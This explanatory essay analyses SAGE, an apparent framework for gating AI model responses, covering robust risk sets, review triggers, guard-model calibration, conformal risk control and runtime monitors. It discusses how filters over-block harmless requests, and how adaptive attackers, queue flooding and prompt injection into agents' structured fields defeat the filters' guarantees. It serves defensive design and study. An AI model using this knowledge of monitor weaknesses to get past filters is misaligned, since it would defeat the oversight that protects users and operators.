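The expected loss of a normal answer is 0.007 + 0.008 + 0.0064 + 0.002 = 0.0234, and that of a limited answer is 0.0056. With a tolerance of 0.05, the robust risks are

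normal answer: 0.95 × 0.0234 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0722

limited answer: 0.95 × 0.0056 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.0203

A ceiling of 0.05 excludes the normal answer and allows the limited one. Refusal and review are presumably allowed too, so SAGE would choose the limited answer if it had the lowest secondary cost of the three.

More than two thirds of the normal answer's robust risk comes from the tolerance e rather than the detectors' evidence. Without the tolerance, its risk would be 0.0234, well under the ceiling. The normal answer becomes inadmissible once e passes about 0.027, and the limited answer once e passes about 0.15. The choice of e can therefore matter more than the detectors' evidence. SAGE has also already made the scores cautious by keeping the highest one for each kind of harm.

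### The Kullback–Leibler alternative

Eslamimehr also allows a different ambiguity set, which contains every distribution within a fixed distance η of the estimate. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(π, estimate) = Σ π(z) × log[π(z) / estimate(z)]

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as π moves probability to conditions that the estimate makes unlikely. The robust risk is then

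K = min over λ > 0 of { λη + λ log E[exp(C/λ)] }

where E is the average under the estimate. A computer can find the minimum by trying values of the single number λ. The worst distribution multiplies each estimated probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

In the invented case, an η of 0.05 gives robust risks of about 0.0655 for the normal answer and 0.0167 for the limited one, so the ceiling again excludes only the normal answer. An η of 0.05 isn't equivalent to an e of 0.05, because they measure different things. The worst distribution under contamination raises the probability of condition 4 from 0.2% to 5.2% and lowers all the others. The worst distribution in the Kullback–Leibler set raises the probability of condition 4 only to 1.3%, but also doubles that of condition 2 and more than quadruples that of condition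 3.

The two sets differ most when the estimate gives a condition a probability of zero. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review of the field, reports that a Kullback–Leibler set can reduce a scenario's probability to zero but can't give a positive probability to a scenario that the estimate has ruled out. If the detectors were certain that a request was benign, the robust risk of a normal answer would be zero under the Kullback–Leibler set for every η, but 0.05 under contamination. Contamination is therefore safer when a detector is confidently wrong, which is the kind of error an attacker wants.

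Both sets are older than language models. Peter Huber introduced the contamination model in 1964 to estimate the centre of a group of measurements when some may come from an unknown source. A later survey with the same title, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), traces worst-case decisions over sets of distributions to Herbert Scarf, who studied in 1958 how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018), Calafiore used a Kullback–Leibler set to choose investments in 2007, and Ben-Tal and colleagues showed in 2013 that most problems with sets of this general type are practical to solve.

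As the 2019 review notes, all distributions inside such a set count equally and those outside it are ignored. In the invented case, a 5.2% chance of imminent severe harm determines the decision, while a 6% chance has no influence because it lies outside the set. The operator can calculate the worst case for a given e, but still has to justify the choice of e.

### When no evidence can admit a response

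Under the contamination formula, the robust risk of a response is always at least e times its largest loss, because an expected loss can't be negative. If that product is above the ceiling, the response is inadmissible whatever probabilities the detectors report, even a probability of 1 that the request is benign. Eslamimehr doesn't mention this consequence.

The invented case falls exactly on this boundary. A normal answer has a largest loss of 1, so with e at 0.05 its robust risk is at least 0.05, which equals the ceiling. It is admissible only if its expected loss is zero, which requires a probability of exactly 1 for the benign condition, and real detectors never report that. With these losses, the ceiling therefore excludes normal answers to practically all requests, not just to the one doubtful request in the example.

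To leave room for evidence, the operator has to choose the tolerance and the ceiling together. Rearranging the formula gives the highest expected loss at which a response is still admissible:

expected loss ≤ (ceiling − e × largest loss) / (1 − e)

If e is 0.01 for a normal answer and the ceiling is 0.05, this limit is 0.0404. The doubtful request is below the limit at 0.0234, so it would get a normal answer. Doubling its risk to 0.0468 would put it over the limit.

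In Eslamimehr's notation, the losses C can also depend on the request. A bread recipe can't help anyone do severe harm, so its largest loss could be close to zero under every condition. This would solve the problem for bread, but something has to identify the request as one about bread. If a detector does this, its errors can make the losses wrong, and the tolerance e doesn't cover those errors.

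Another kind of ambiguity set can shrink as evidence arrives. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guard that ranks many theories of how the world works by their probability given the data so far. The guard keeps a theory if that theory holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all higher-ranked theories. It blocks an action if any remaining theory gives the action a probability of harm above a threshold. If α is small enough, the true theory probably never drops out, and as long as it remains, the highest estimate among the remaining theories is at least the true probability of harm.

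Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simple game. In each of up to 25 rounds, an agent chose among ten actions with unknown rewards, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. Across 10,000 games, guards with α close to 0 blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare and the agent earned little. Guards with α close to 1 blocked few actions, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guard did about as well as one that simply averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The game is very different from a content filter, but the result is a reason not to assume that a worst-case rule will beat an average. The first open question the paper lists is how to limit overcaution.

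The game also shows that a ceiling on each action's risk doesn't limit the total risk. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 rounds is 93%. SAGE's ceiling likewise applies to one response at a time.

### The trigger for close decisions

SAGE doesn't always use the response that the two-step rule selects. It sends the request to internal review if the system's uncertainty score is too high, or if the gap between the two lowest robust risks among the legal responses is smaller than a set threshold. If nobody has authorised a review, it refuses. Eslamimehr says this outcome represents uncertainty about the policy, not dangerous intent.

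The near-tie trigger sends a request to a person when the two lowest catastrophic risks are close. The responses with those risks will usually be refusal and review, because neither gives the user any dangerous help. If both have a robust risk of zero, the gap is zero for every request, and the trigger fires at any positive threshold. More generally, the second-lowest risk can't be higher than the larger of the risks for refusal and review, so the trigger fires whenever both are below the threshold. Even a request for a bread recipe would then go to review, or get a refusal if no review was available. Eslamimehr doesn't discuss this case, but it follows from his formula.

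Removing review from the legal responses doesn't fix the trigger. In the invented case, the two lowest risks would then be zero for refusal and 0.0203 for the limited answer. The limited answer's risk would fall to 0.015 if the detectors assigned a probability of 1 to the request being benign, and rise to 0.3 if they assigned a probability of 1 to imminent severe harm. The gap between the two lowest risks is therefore smallest for the safest request. With a threshold of 0.018, SAGE would refuse the benign request and leave the dangerous one to the ordinary rule.

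Setting the threshold to zero switches this trigger off, because the gap can't be negative. A more useful version would measure how close a response is to the ceiling. An operator could flag a request for review if the most useful response narrowly missed the ceiling, because a slightly different estimate would then change the decision.

### Strict priority or weighted costs

SAGE gives catastrophic risk strict priority over everything else. The usual alternative is to put all costs on one scale and choose the lowest total. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, does this by combining the cost of an answer with the costs of a retry, a human review and each class of failure, weighted by how likely they are.

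One argument for strict priority is that a sum can hide a single high risk. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) describes a robot that scores its instructions for three kinds of risk. In one example, the robot's destination is missing from its map, so the instruction scores 0.9 out of 1 on one kind of risk and zero on the other two. The weighted total is only 0.36, which would lead the robot to ask for clarification, but a separate limit on each kind of risk makes it reject the instruction instead.

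Weights are also hard to justify. Suppose a limited answer has an inconvenience of 0.5 for the user and a normal answer has none. With a weight w on robust risk, the totals in the invented case are 0.0722w for the normal answer and 0.0203w + 0.5 for the limited one. The limited answer has the lower total if w is above 9.6, but it would be hard to show that 10 is the right weight and 9 is wrong. Eslamimehr argues that convenience for many users can't justify a response that makes terrorism or a cyberattack materially easier, and strict priority rules out that trade-off.

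Leaving the trade-off to a language model makes matters worse. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) compared models on decisions about whether to act on a case or escalate it, in five fields including content moderation. In the simplest version of such a decision, if a mistake costs 50 times as much as a review, a model should escalate any case where its chance of being right is below 98%. The models' implicit thresholds varied widely, and neither size nor architecture predicted them. The models also misestimated their own accuracy, in ways that differed from model to model. Training them to reason explicitly about costs and uncertainty helped, so delegating the trade-off to a model can work if the operator states the costs.

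One argument for weighted costs is that setting a ceiling also requires a value judgement. An operator who sets it at 0.05 has decided how much catastrophic risk to accept for a useful answer, just less openly. A ceiling also makes small differences in risk decisive, since it forbids a response with a risk of 0.0501, however useful, but allows one with a risk of 0.0499.

Below the ceiling, SAGE can be less cautious than a weighted sum, because once a response qualifies, its catastrophic risk no longer affects the choice. If the ceiling were 0.10, both answers in the invented case would qualify, and SAGE would choose the normal answer if its secondary cost were even slightly lower, although its catastrophic risk is 3.6 times as high. A weighted sum would still count that difference in risk.

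The robot planner combines the two approaches. It checks the ceilings first, then applies thresholds to the weighted total, which still includes all three risks. SAGE could do the same by including robust risk in its secondary cost, which would keep the absolute limit and make differences in risk below it count.

### Three rules on the same scores

An experiment in *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2025) shows how much the choice of rule can matter. It used 440 harmful requests, each with 16 ready-made responses that people had labelled as safe or harmful. Three rules chose among the responses using the same Llama Guard risk scores. The first took the response with the lowest score. The second excluded responses scoring above 0.5 and took the most helpful of the rest, much as SAGE does. The third, the paper's own rule, looked for the most helpful mixture of responses whose average risk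 stayed under a cap, then drew one response from that mixture.

| Rule | Requests that got a safe response, of 440 | Quality of refusals (scale of 1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 436 | 1.99 |
| Exclude, then most helpful | 284 | 2.02 |
| Cap on average risk | 419 | 2.11 |

The rule most like SAGE's performed by far the worst. Even the strictest threshold tested, 0.1, raised its count only to 338. Llama Guard's errors probably explain much of this. It missed 42% of the harmful responses, and a harmful response that gets past the filter may well look like the most helpful one left. Any rule that applies a ceiling and then selects for usefulness has this weakness, because it tends to pick the responses the detector missed. SAGE is less vulnerable if its limited answers are safe by design, but an operator should test the whole rule, not just the detector.

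The cap on average risk isn't a good replacement for a ceiling on catastrophic risk. In the invented case, if a limited answer is half as useful as a normal one, the best mixture under a cap of 0.05 gives the normal answer 57% of the time, even though that answer's own risk is 0.0722. A user who asked three times would have a 92% chance of getting it at least once. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh also suggest always choosing the most likely response in the mixture, for consistency, but here that would be the normal answer.

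Two of their mathematical results apply more widely. If every risk score may be wrong by up to s, lowering the cap by 2s keeps the true average risk within the original cap. The factor is 2 because they measure risk relative to a safe fallback answer, whose score may also be wrong. They also prove that when the most helpful mixture would exceed the cap, the best permitted mixture has a risk exactly at the cap. If two mixtures at the cap are about equally helpful, tiny changes in the scores can switch the choice or force the fallback. A penalty that rises smoothly around the cap avoids such jumps but, like a weighted sum, sometimes allows risk slightly above the cap in return for a large gain in helpfulness.

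### What guaranteed blocking costs

Strict priority could suggest the stronger goal of a filter that blocks every harmful output and allows everything else. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) treat a policy as a precisely defined set of forbidden outputs and assume the model can produce every finite string of text. They prove that, under these assumptions, a perfect filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a given output is forbidden.

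A perfect filter exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. If there is such an algorithm, the filter can run it. Conversely, given a perfect filter, one can decide whether any text is forbidden by searching through prompts and random choices until the model produces that text, then checking whether the filter blocks it.

An algorithm can check whether a text contains any phrase on a banned list, but no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it would ever perform some harmful action, such as deleting a certain file. Take any program M and write a new program that first runs M, with no outside effects, and then deletes the file. The new program is harmful exactly if M eventually stops. A perfect filter could therefore be used to determine whether any program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this.

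For an undecidable policy, a filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. If it wrongly blocked only a finite number, a programmer could list those as exceptions and make the filter perfect, which is impossible.

This result is less damaging to real filters than it sounds. Actual models have a maximum output length, so the number of possible outputs is finite, and in principle a perfect filter exists for any policy. In practice, the list of forbidden outputs could be impractically long, and for an undecidable policy no general method can produce the right filter for every length limit. The theorem also doesn't account for how often each output occurs. For any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks only an arbitrarily small share of permitted ones. It could pass only the permitted outputs from a finite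 list that covers nearly all traffic.

The proof therefore gives no figure for how many useful answers a real filter has to withhold, but it does rule out a general promise of perfect filtering for policies that depend on what a text means or does. Amer and colleagues recommend that such policies state a tolerated error rate for a given pattern of use and kind of attacker. They also point out that a guarantee can be easier to give for actions than for text. A program that monitors and can block every action an AI agent takes can enforce a ban on specified actions exactly.

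They also suggest, without claiming to have shown it, that a security tool that blocks too much might hide the unfamiliar technique a defender needs to recognise a vulnerability. This possibility exposes an assumption in SAGE. Eslamimehr's catastrophic loss covers only harm that a response enables, so the harm done by refusing counts only as a secondary cost. But a refusal could be catastrophic for a hospital trying to stop an attack on its systems. An operator could give refusal a high catastrophic loss for such requests, so that the ceiling limits the risk of withholding help as well as the risk of giving it.

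## Letting a detector answer "unknown"

A detector that can only answer "harmful" or "harmless" has to guess when it can't classify an item reliably. SAGE and many other designs also let it abstain by answering "unknown". That answer can mean three things. Suppose a rule forbids an AI agent from sending confidential documents to outsiders without a manager's approval.

- The detector can't classify the item. It can't tell whether a document is confidential, though a better detector or a person might be able to.
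- The system didn't observe the relevant event. The approval log was offline, so the records don't show whether the manager approved. A better classifier wouldn't help.
- The future could still change the verdict. The agent hasn't sent anything yet, so it may still keep or break the rule, and the system only has to keep watching.

SAGE has roughly one signal for each meaning of "unknown": an uncertainty score, a score for the quality of the evidence, and a monitor's verdict of "?". An operator who merged these signals might send a case to a reviewer when the problem was a broken log. The third meaning matters for monitors that follow a whole conversation. The first concerns one detector and one item, and statisticians have had a rule for it since 1970.

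### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow's reject rule compares the expected cost of deciding a case with the cost of passing it to someone else. Suppose a miss costs 100, a wrongful block 1 and a review 0.5, and reviewers are always right. If a request is harmful with probability p, the expected costs are

allow: 100p

block: 1 − p

review: 0.5

Allowing has the lowest expected loss when p is below 0.005, blocking when p is above 0.5, and review in between. Without reviewers, the operator would allow requests with p below about 0.0099 and block the rest. Most of the review range is above that threshold, so the main benefit of review is letting through harmless requests that the filter would otherwise block.

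The range shrinks quickly if reviewers make mistakes. If they miss 5% of the harmful requests they see, the expected loss from a review is 0.5 + 5p, and blocking has a lower expected loss once p passes 0.083 instead of 0.5.

Selective classification means classifying with the option to abstain. Researchers measure it by coverage, the share of items the classifier decides, and by selective risk, its error rate on those items. Either measure can be misleading without the other. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that scored very well on the items it decided, but only because it decided a few easy ones. In a real service, it would have passed most cases to a person or a stronger model.

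### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

Chow's rule needs calibrated probabilities, so about 30% of the requests that a detector scores at 0.3 should be harmful. Researchers usually measure calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a detector's verdicts into bins by confidence, and in each bin compare the average confidence with the share of verdicts that were right:

ECE = Σ (share of verdicts in bin) × |share right − average confidence|

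A detector that was 95% confident on average but right only 80% of the time would have an ECE of at least 15%.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses, and most models gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. Calibration also varied widely between benchmarks, with Llama Guard 3's ECE on prompts ranging from 7.6% to 33.4%.

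A detector can classify prompts accurately and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. On a set of jailbreak prompts, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. An operator could reasonably use its verdicts on those prompts but not its probabilities.

More recent results are better but uneven. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that extra training cut the calibration error of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40%, but left it between 23% and 29% on one benchmark. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 8.75% for its own guard, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. A guard for images and text in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) had an error of 4.3%, which a simple correction reduced to 1.5%.

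That correction, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number chosen on labelled examples. A temperature of 2 turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.91. Scaling keeps the items in the same order, so it can't make a detector better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Liu and colleagues found that it worked well for responses, but that for prompts, correcting the guard's bias towards one label worked better. This second correction needs no labelled examples.

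Even an ECE of 1.5% is three times a threshold of 0.005. The ECE is an average over all bins, so it can hide a serious error in the range where the operator chooses between allowing and reviewing. The operator should check the calibration of scores near each threshold separately.

A change in the base rate causes a bigger problem. Lek and colleagues' guard measures how well a text fits each of the two labels:

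s = log P(text, given unsafe) − log P(text, given safe)

The detector converts its score s to a probability with the logistic function, which is correct only if half of all texts are unsafe. If 0.01% of requests are harmful, the operator has to subtract 9.2 from s before converting it. This correction turns a reported probability of 0.98 into 0.005, and 0.9999 into 0.5. A review range of 0.005 to 0.5 therefore corresponds to reported probabilities of 0.98 to 0.9999. An operator who applied 0.005 and 0.5 directly to the reported probabilities would block large numbers of harmless requests.

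Some detectors can't make such fine distinctions. The 2026 paper on reasoning guardrails also tested a guard that reasons before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When the researchers allowed it to flag only 1% of harmless items, it kept about a tenth of its recall. Under Chow's rule, such a guard would almost never answer "unknown", however often it was wrong, because so few of its scores fall in the middle.

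A single probability also can't show every kind of uncertainty about a request. A detector might report a 0.001 probability of harm because it has seen thousands of similar harmless requests, or because it misclassifies a new kind of harmful request. SAGE's separate uncertainty score is meant to cover such cases, but Eslamimehr gives no formula for it.

### Conformal risk control, step by step

Conformal risk control sets a threshold without relying on the detector's probabilities. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it for any loss that has an upper limit and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. A miss is such a loss, because lowering a detector's threshold can only reduce the number of misses. For a detector, the method has four steps:

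1. Collect n harmful requests that played no part in training the detector, and score them.
2. Choose a target α for the miss rate.
3. For each possible threshold, count the harmful requests that score below it. Call this number k.
4. Choose the highest threshold for which (k + 1) / (n + 1) is at most α.

With 999 harmful examples and a target of 1%, (k + 1) / 1,000 must be at most 0.01, so the threshold may miss at most nine of them. The general formula, for a loss between 0 and B, is

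n/(n + 1) × average loss + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

The last term treats the next case as if the system had already failed on it.

To prove the result for misses, we rank the next harmful request together with the 999 examples by score, assuming no ties. The threshold is the tenth-lowest score among the examples, so the detector misses the new request only if its score is among the ten lowest of the 1,000. If the new request is equally likely to have any rank, the chance that it is among those ten is exactly 10 in 1,000.

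With n harmful examples, the smallest target an operator can certify is 1/(n + 1), which requires a threshold that misses none of them. A target of 1% needs at least 99 harmful examples, and 0.1% needs at least 999. With fewer, the method falls back on the most cautious setting, which for a filter means flagging everything.

An operator can also calibrate a whole veto stack this way. If the detectors share one threshold, running the four steps on each request's highest score limits the joint miss rate directly, without requiring an assumption about independence or a value for γ. The method does assume that future harmful requests resemble the examples.

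The method can also define "unknown" as the range of scores between two thresholds. The operator uses harmful examples to set the lower threshold, below which the stack allows a request, and harmless examples to set the upper one, above which it blocks. Detector A from the running example misses 5% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones. If a lower threshold would reduce its misses to 1% but flag 10% of harmless requests, then with both thresholds A answers "unknown" on 4% of harmful requests and 9% of harmless ones. In a million requests, that means about 90,000 reviews to find four more harmful requests.

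The method can't minimise Chow's total cost directly, because a more cautious system has fewer misses but more wrongful blocks, so the total may rise or fall. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with such a loss, the expected result can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) addresses this problem by splitting the proof into two parts. First, a loss that never rises with caution makes the method stable, which roughly means that adding the new case to the examples wouldn't undermine the chosen threshold. Second, stability gives the guarantee, so other stable methods can have a guarantee too.

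### What the guarantee covers

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit that the guarantee is an average over both the examples the operator happened to collect and the request that comes next. If many operators each collected 999 examples and set a threshold, their average miss rate would be at most 1%, but a particular operator's could be higher. Under the conditions of the proof, and if the examples are independent, a threshold that misses nine of the 999 examples has a true miss rate above 1% in about 46% of cases and above 1.5% in about 7%.

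Angelopoulos and colleagues found the same spread in their experiments. In one, they set a target of at most 10% for the share of diseased tissue that a program missed in medical images. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the average was 9.87% and the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many runs exceeded the target. An operator who wants 95% confidence that a particular threshold misses at most 1% of harmful requests can accept only four misses among the 999 examples instead of nine.

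The guarantee is also an average over kinds of harm. If 5% of harmful requests concern weapons, a detector could miss 20% of those and nothing else, and still meet a 1% target. With a target of α, a kind of harm that makes up a share p of harmful requests can have a miss rate as high as α/p.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied this in AI agents that fill in structured commands, such as a payment with an account number and a message. Attackers try to change these fields through text that the agent reads. Fields that set where something goes, such as a recipient or an account, made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% limit on the overall failure rate still allowed about 8% of them to fail. On one benchmark, a filter kept its overall failure rate at 2.9%, below its 10% limit, while letting through every attacked field of this type.

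Rahman and colleagues solve this by setting a separate threshold for each type of field, and an operator could do the same for each kind of harm. But each type then needs enough examples of its own. The researchers had at most 22 fields containing passwords or other credentials in any calibration set. The smallest target they could certify for these fields averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model, so they had to pool such rare types.

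### Why adaptive users break it

The proof assumes that the calibration examples and the next request are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A user who learns from refusals breaks this condition. The calibration examples came from people who had never encountered this threshold, while the user's tenth attempt depends on the results of the previous nine. Because the user is trying to lower the new request's score, it is more likely than the other requests to have one of the ten lowest scores.

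Ordinary changes in traffic can do similar damage. Suppose a new kind of request grows to 20% of harmful traffic, and the detector misses half of these requests. If the miss rate on other harmful traffic stays at 1%, the overall miss rate rises to 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues bound the rise in the miss rate using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Their bound adds up the distances between the new case and each example. With 999 examples at a distance of 0.001 each, the sum is almost 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. If the examples all come independently from one source and the new case comes independently from another, a simpler argument limits the rise to the distance between the two sources, so in this case the miss rate could rise from 1% to at most 1.1%. But attackers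 don't have to stay close to the examples, so the distance may be near 1.

If the operator knows how the mix of requests has changed, weighting the examples can restore a guarantee. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, 2024) gives more weight to examples more relevant to the new case. This can help with gradual drift, but an operator can't give weight to a kind of attack that is missing from the examples.

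### SAGE's version of the theorem

Eslamimehr states the guarantee as

expected risk ≤ α + O(1/n)

where O(1/n) stands for a term that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. The original theorem has no such term. Its upper limit is α for any number of examples. The 1/n term appears only in a lower limit, which shows that the method isn't needlessly cautious. Under some extra conditions, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1). The confusion may come from the summary of the original paper, which calls the method "tight up to" a factor of this size.

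SAGE's statement is therefore true but weaker than it needs to be, which matters for small samples. With 99 examples and a 1% target, an extra term of 1/n would double the permitted miss rate. The extra term is appropriate for a simpler method that omits the correction and accepts any threshold with at most 1% misses among the examples. With 1,000 examples, that method would allow ten misses, giving an expected miss rate of 11/1,001, or about 1.1%.

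SAGE suspends its guarantee when traffic changes, and Eslamimehr claims no guarantee if a change goes unmeasured. An operator still needs a way to notice the change, and attackers have no reason to make it visible.

### When a guarantee forces abstention

A weak detector can meet a strict target only by abstaining often. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum. Let μ be the error rate of a system that answers everything and α the highest acceptable error rate among the answers it gives. In the best case, the system abstains only on items that it would have got wrong. If it abstains on a share a of all items, the remaining error rate is (μ − a)/(1 − a). Setting this to at most α gives

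a ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

A system with a 24% error rate has to abstain on at least 15.6% of items to reach a 10% error rate on the items it answers. At an initial error rate of 42%, the minimum is 35.6%. More calibration data can't lower these minimums. Real systems have to abstain more often because their scores don't perfectly separate errors from correct answers, so they also abstain on some items they would have answered correctly.

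Kotte tested six open models on tasks such as extracting names and answering factual questions, not on harm filters. Depending on the statistical method, he could certify only 51 to 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. When he calibrated a system on one dataset and used it on another, it exceeded the error target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold as results came in didn't help. A monitor that was given the truth about every item, including those the system had abstained on, stayed within the target in all 16 cases. On easier data, it still released 65% to 97% of answers.

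Kotte also proves that no method can maintain such a guarantee under arbitrary change if it receives outcomes only for the answers it releases. A filter's operator often has the opposite problem, because reviewers see the requests that a detector flagged or couldn't classify, but nobody checks the rest, which include the misses.

A filter also needs a different target, one that limits the share of harmful requests it allows. When only 0.01% of requests are harmful, a service with no filter already meets a target of "at most 1% of allowed requests are harmful". In the example with detector A, getting from a 5% miss rate to 1% meant that A had to stop allowing at least another 4% of harmful requests. The formula doesn't limit how many harmless requests A would hold back along with them.

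### Combining verdicts from several detectors

The cautious way to combine three-valued verdicts extends the veto rule. If any detector answers "harmful", the stack answers "harmful". Otherwise, if any detector answers "unknown", the stack answers "unknown". It answers "harmless" only if every detector does.

Abstentions then accumulate as false alarms do. If three detectors each abstain on 3% of harmless requests and flag none of them as harmful, the stack answers "unknown" on between 3% and 9% of them, or 30,000 to 90,000 per million. The rate is 3% if all three abstain on the same requests, 9% if no two abstain on the same request, and 8.7% if they abstain independently. One broken detector that always abstains would make almost every request unknown, so the operator should track each detector's abstention rate separately.

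An operator could instead ignore abstentions as long as at least one detector gives a verdict. This would help if, for example, two detectors worked only in English and the third was reliable in many languages. But the stack then depends entirely on the detectors that give a verdict. If A and B abstain on a kind of request and C misses 10% of harmful requests of that kind, the stack misses 10% too. Ignoring an abstention is safe only where tests show that the remaining detectors are good enough on their own.

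Even 30,000 unknown cases are more than Chow's rule would send to review at the costs given earlier. Calibrated probabilities have to add up to 100, the number of harmful requests, so at most 20,000 requests can have a probability of 0.005 or more. If detectors abstain more often than that, either they are abstaining on requests that aren't worth a review, or the operator considers a miss more than 100 times as bad as a wrongful block.

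### What to do with an unknown request

The operator can allow an unknown request, block it, give a limited answer or send it to a reviewer. The best choice depends mainly on the loss from a miss. Suppose 60,000 harmless requests and five harmful ones are marked unknown. A wrongful block counts as a loss of 1 and a review as 0.5, as before. A limited answer counts as a loss of 0.1 for a harmless user and removes 90% of the harm from a harmful request. The table gives the total loss from treating all the unknown requests the same way.

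| Response to unknown requests (invented example) | A miss costs 100 | A miss costs 10,000 | A miss costs 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 500 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Limited answer | 6,050 | 11,000 | 56,000 |
| Human review | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Block | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

Allowing gives the lowest loss for mild harms, a limited answer for serious ones and review for the most severe. Blocking never gives the lowest loss here, because a perfect review carries half the loss of a wrongful block. Blocking becomes relevant when there aren't enough reviewers.

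If the million requests arrive in one day and a reviewer can judge 200 cases a day, the 60,000 unknown cases need 300 reviewers. With 50 reviewers, the service can check 10,000 and needs a default response for the other 50,000, or the queue will grow every day. The operator should send reviewers the cases with the highest expected harm, since cases taken in order of arrival would mostly be harmless. Attackers can also fill the queue with confusing requests, so the default response has to be acceptable even if it becomes the usual one.

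A stronger model can do some of the reviewing, and *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses conformal risk control to decide when to consult one. A first model scores the possible actions. If the top-scoring action leads all others by more than a set margin, the system takes it. Otherwise a more cautious model, or a person, chooses among the actions within that margin of the top score. A few hundred past cases are enough to set the margin so that the average loss stays under a limit. But the cautious model's scores define the loss, so the guarantee doesn't cover that model's mistakes. If both models fail to recognise the same kind of harm, they may both give a harmful action the top score, and the measured loss will be zero.

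SAGE does not make this comparison for a highly uncertain request. It sends the request to review or, if nobody has authorised a review, refuses it. The reviewers' workload therefore doesn't affect how many uncertain requests SAGE sends them. The illustrative numbers in Eslamimehr's formal model give 0.06 reviews per event, which would be 60,000 per million requests. An operator could stop authorising reviews when the queue is full, but SAGE would then refuse every further uncertain request. Reviewers may also make more mistakes because SAGE shows them so little of the user's data.

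The review-or-refuse rule also excludes limited answers. In the invented example, refusing all the unknown requests is better than giving limited answers only if one miss is worse than 108,000 wrongful blocks. That ratio may be reasonable for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but hardly for harassment, which SAGE's detectors also cover. An operator could therefore review or refuse unknown requests for the most severe kinds of harm and give limited answers for the rest.

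## Monitors that follow a whole conversation

A detector judges one item at a time, but some rules are about sequences. An AI agent might open a data feed to a partner and, two steps later, save a patient's record where that feed can reach it. Either action alone can be harmless. To catch the combination, a system needs a monitor, a program that reads the trace (the events recorded so far) and checks it against a rule. A three-valued monitor like SAGE's can also report "undecided", which, unlike a detector's "unknown", usually means only that later events could still change the outcome.

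### Rules about time

Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It starts from statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the service released an unsafe output". It joins them with "and", "or", "not" and "if", and adds a few words for time:

- **always p**: p is true now and at every later step
- **eventually p**: p is true now or at some later step
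- **next p**: p is true at the following step
- **p until q**: q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before that

Two of SAGE's rules limit when the system may pass information to outsiders:

always (if disclosure, then valid authorisation and human approval)

always (if no valid authorisation, then next: no disclosure)

The second rule adds a timing requirement to the first. At every step after the initial one, a disclosure needs an authorisation that was already valid one step earlier, so one that appears at the same step as the disclosure isn't enough.

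A deadline needs no new operator, because "within two steps p" means that p is true now, at the next step or at the one after that. For example, SAGE has a rule that within a fixed number of steps after each breach, the system must restrict the service, contain the problem or return to an earlier version.

### Three verdicts on an unfinished trace

"Always" and "eventually" refer to an endless future, while a monitor has only a finite trace. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart solved this in 2006 by considering every infinite way in which the trace could continue. Leucker (2025), in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*, restates their definition, which SAGE also uses:

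- **satisfied**, if every continuation satisfies the rule
- **violated**, if every continuation violates it
- **undecided**, in all other cases

The first two verdicts are final. As the trace grows, possible continuations are only ruled out, never added, so if all of them violated the rule before, all the remaining ones still do.

The table follows three rules through an invented trace. The verdicts are those after each step.

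| Step | Event | The service never releases an unsafe output | The operator contains every breach within two steps | The service eventually answers every request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request arrives | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 2 | The service gives a safe answer | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 3 | A breach occurs | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 4 | The operator contains it | undecided | undecided | undecided |
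| 5 | A second breach occurs and a second request arrives | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 6 | Nothing | undecided | undecided | undecided |
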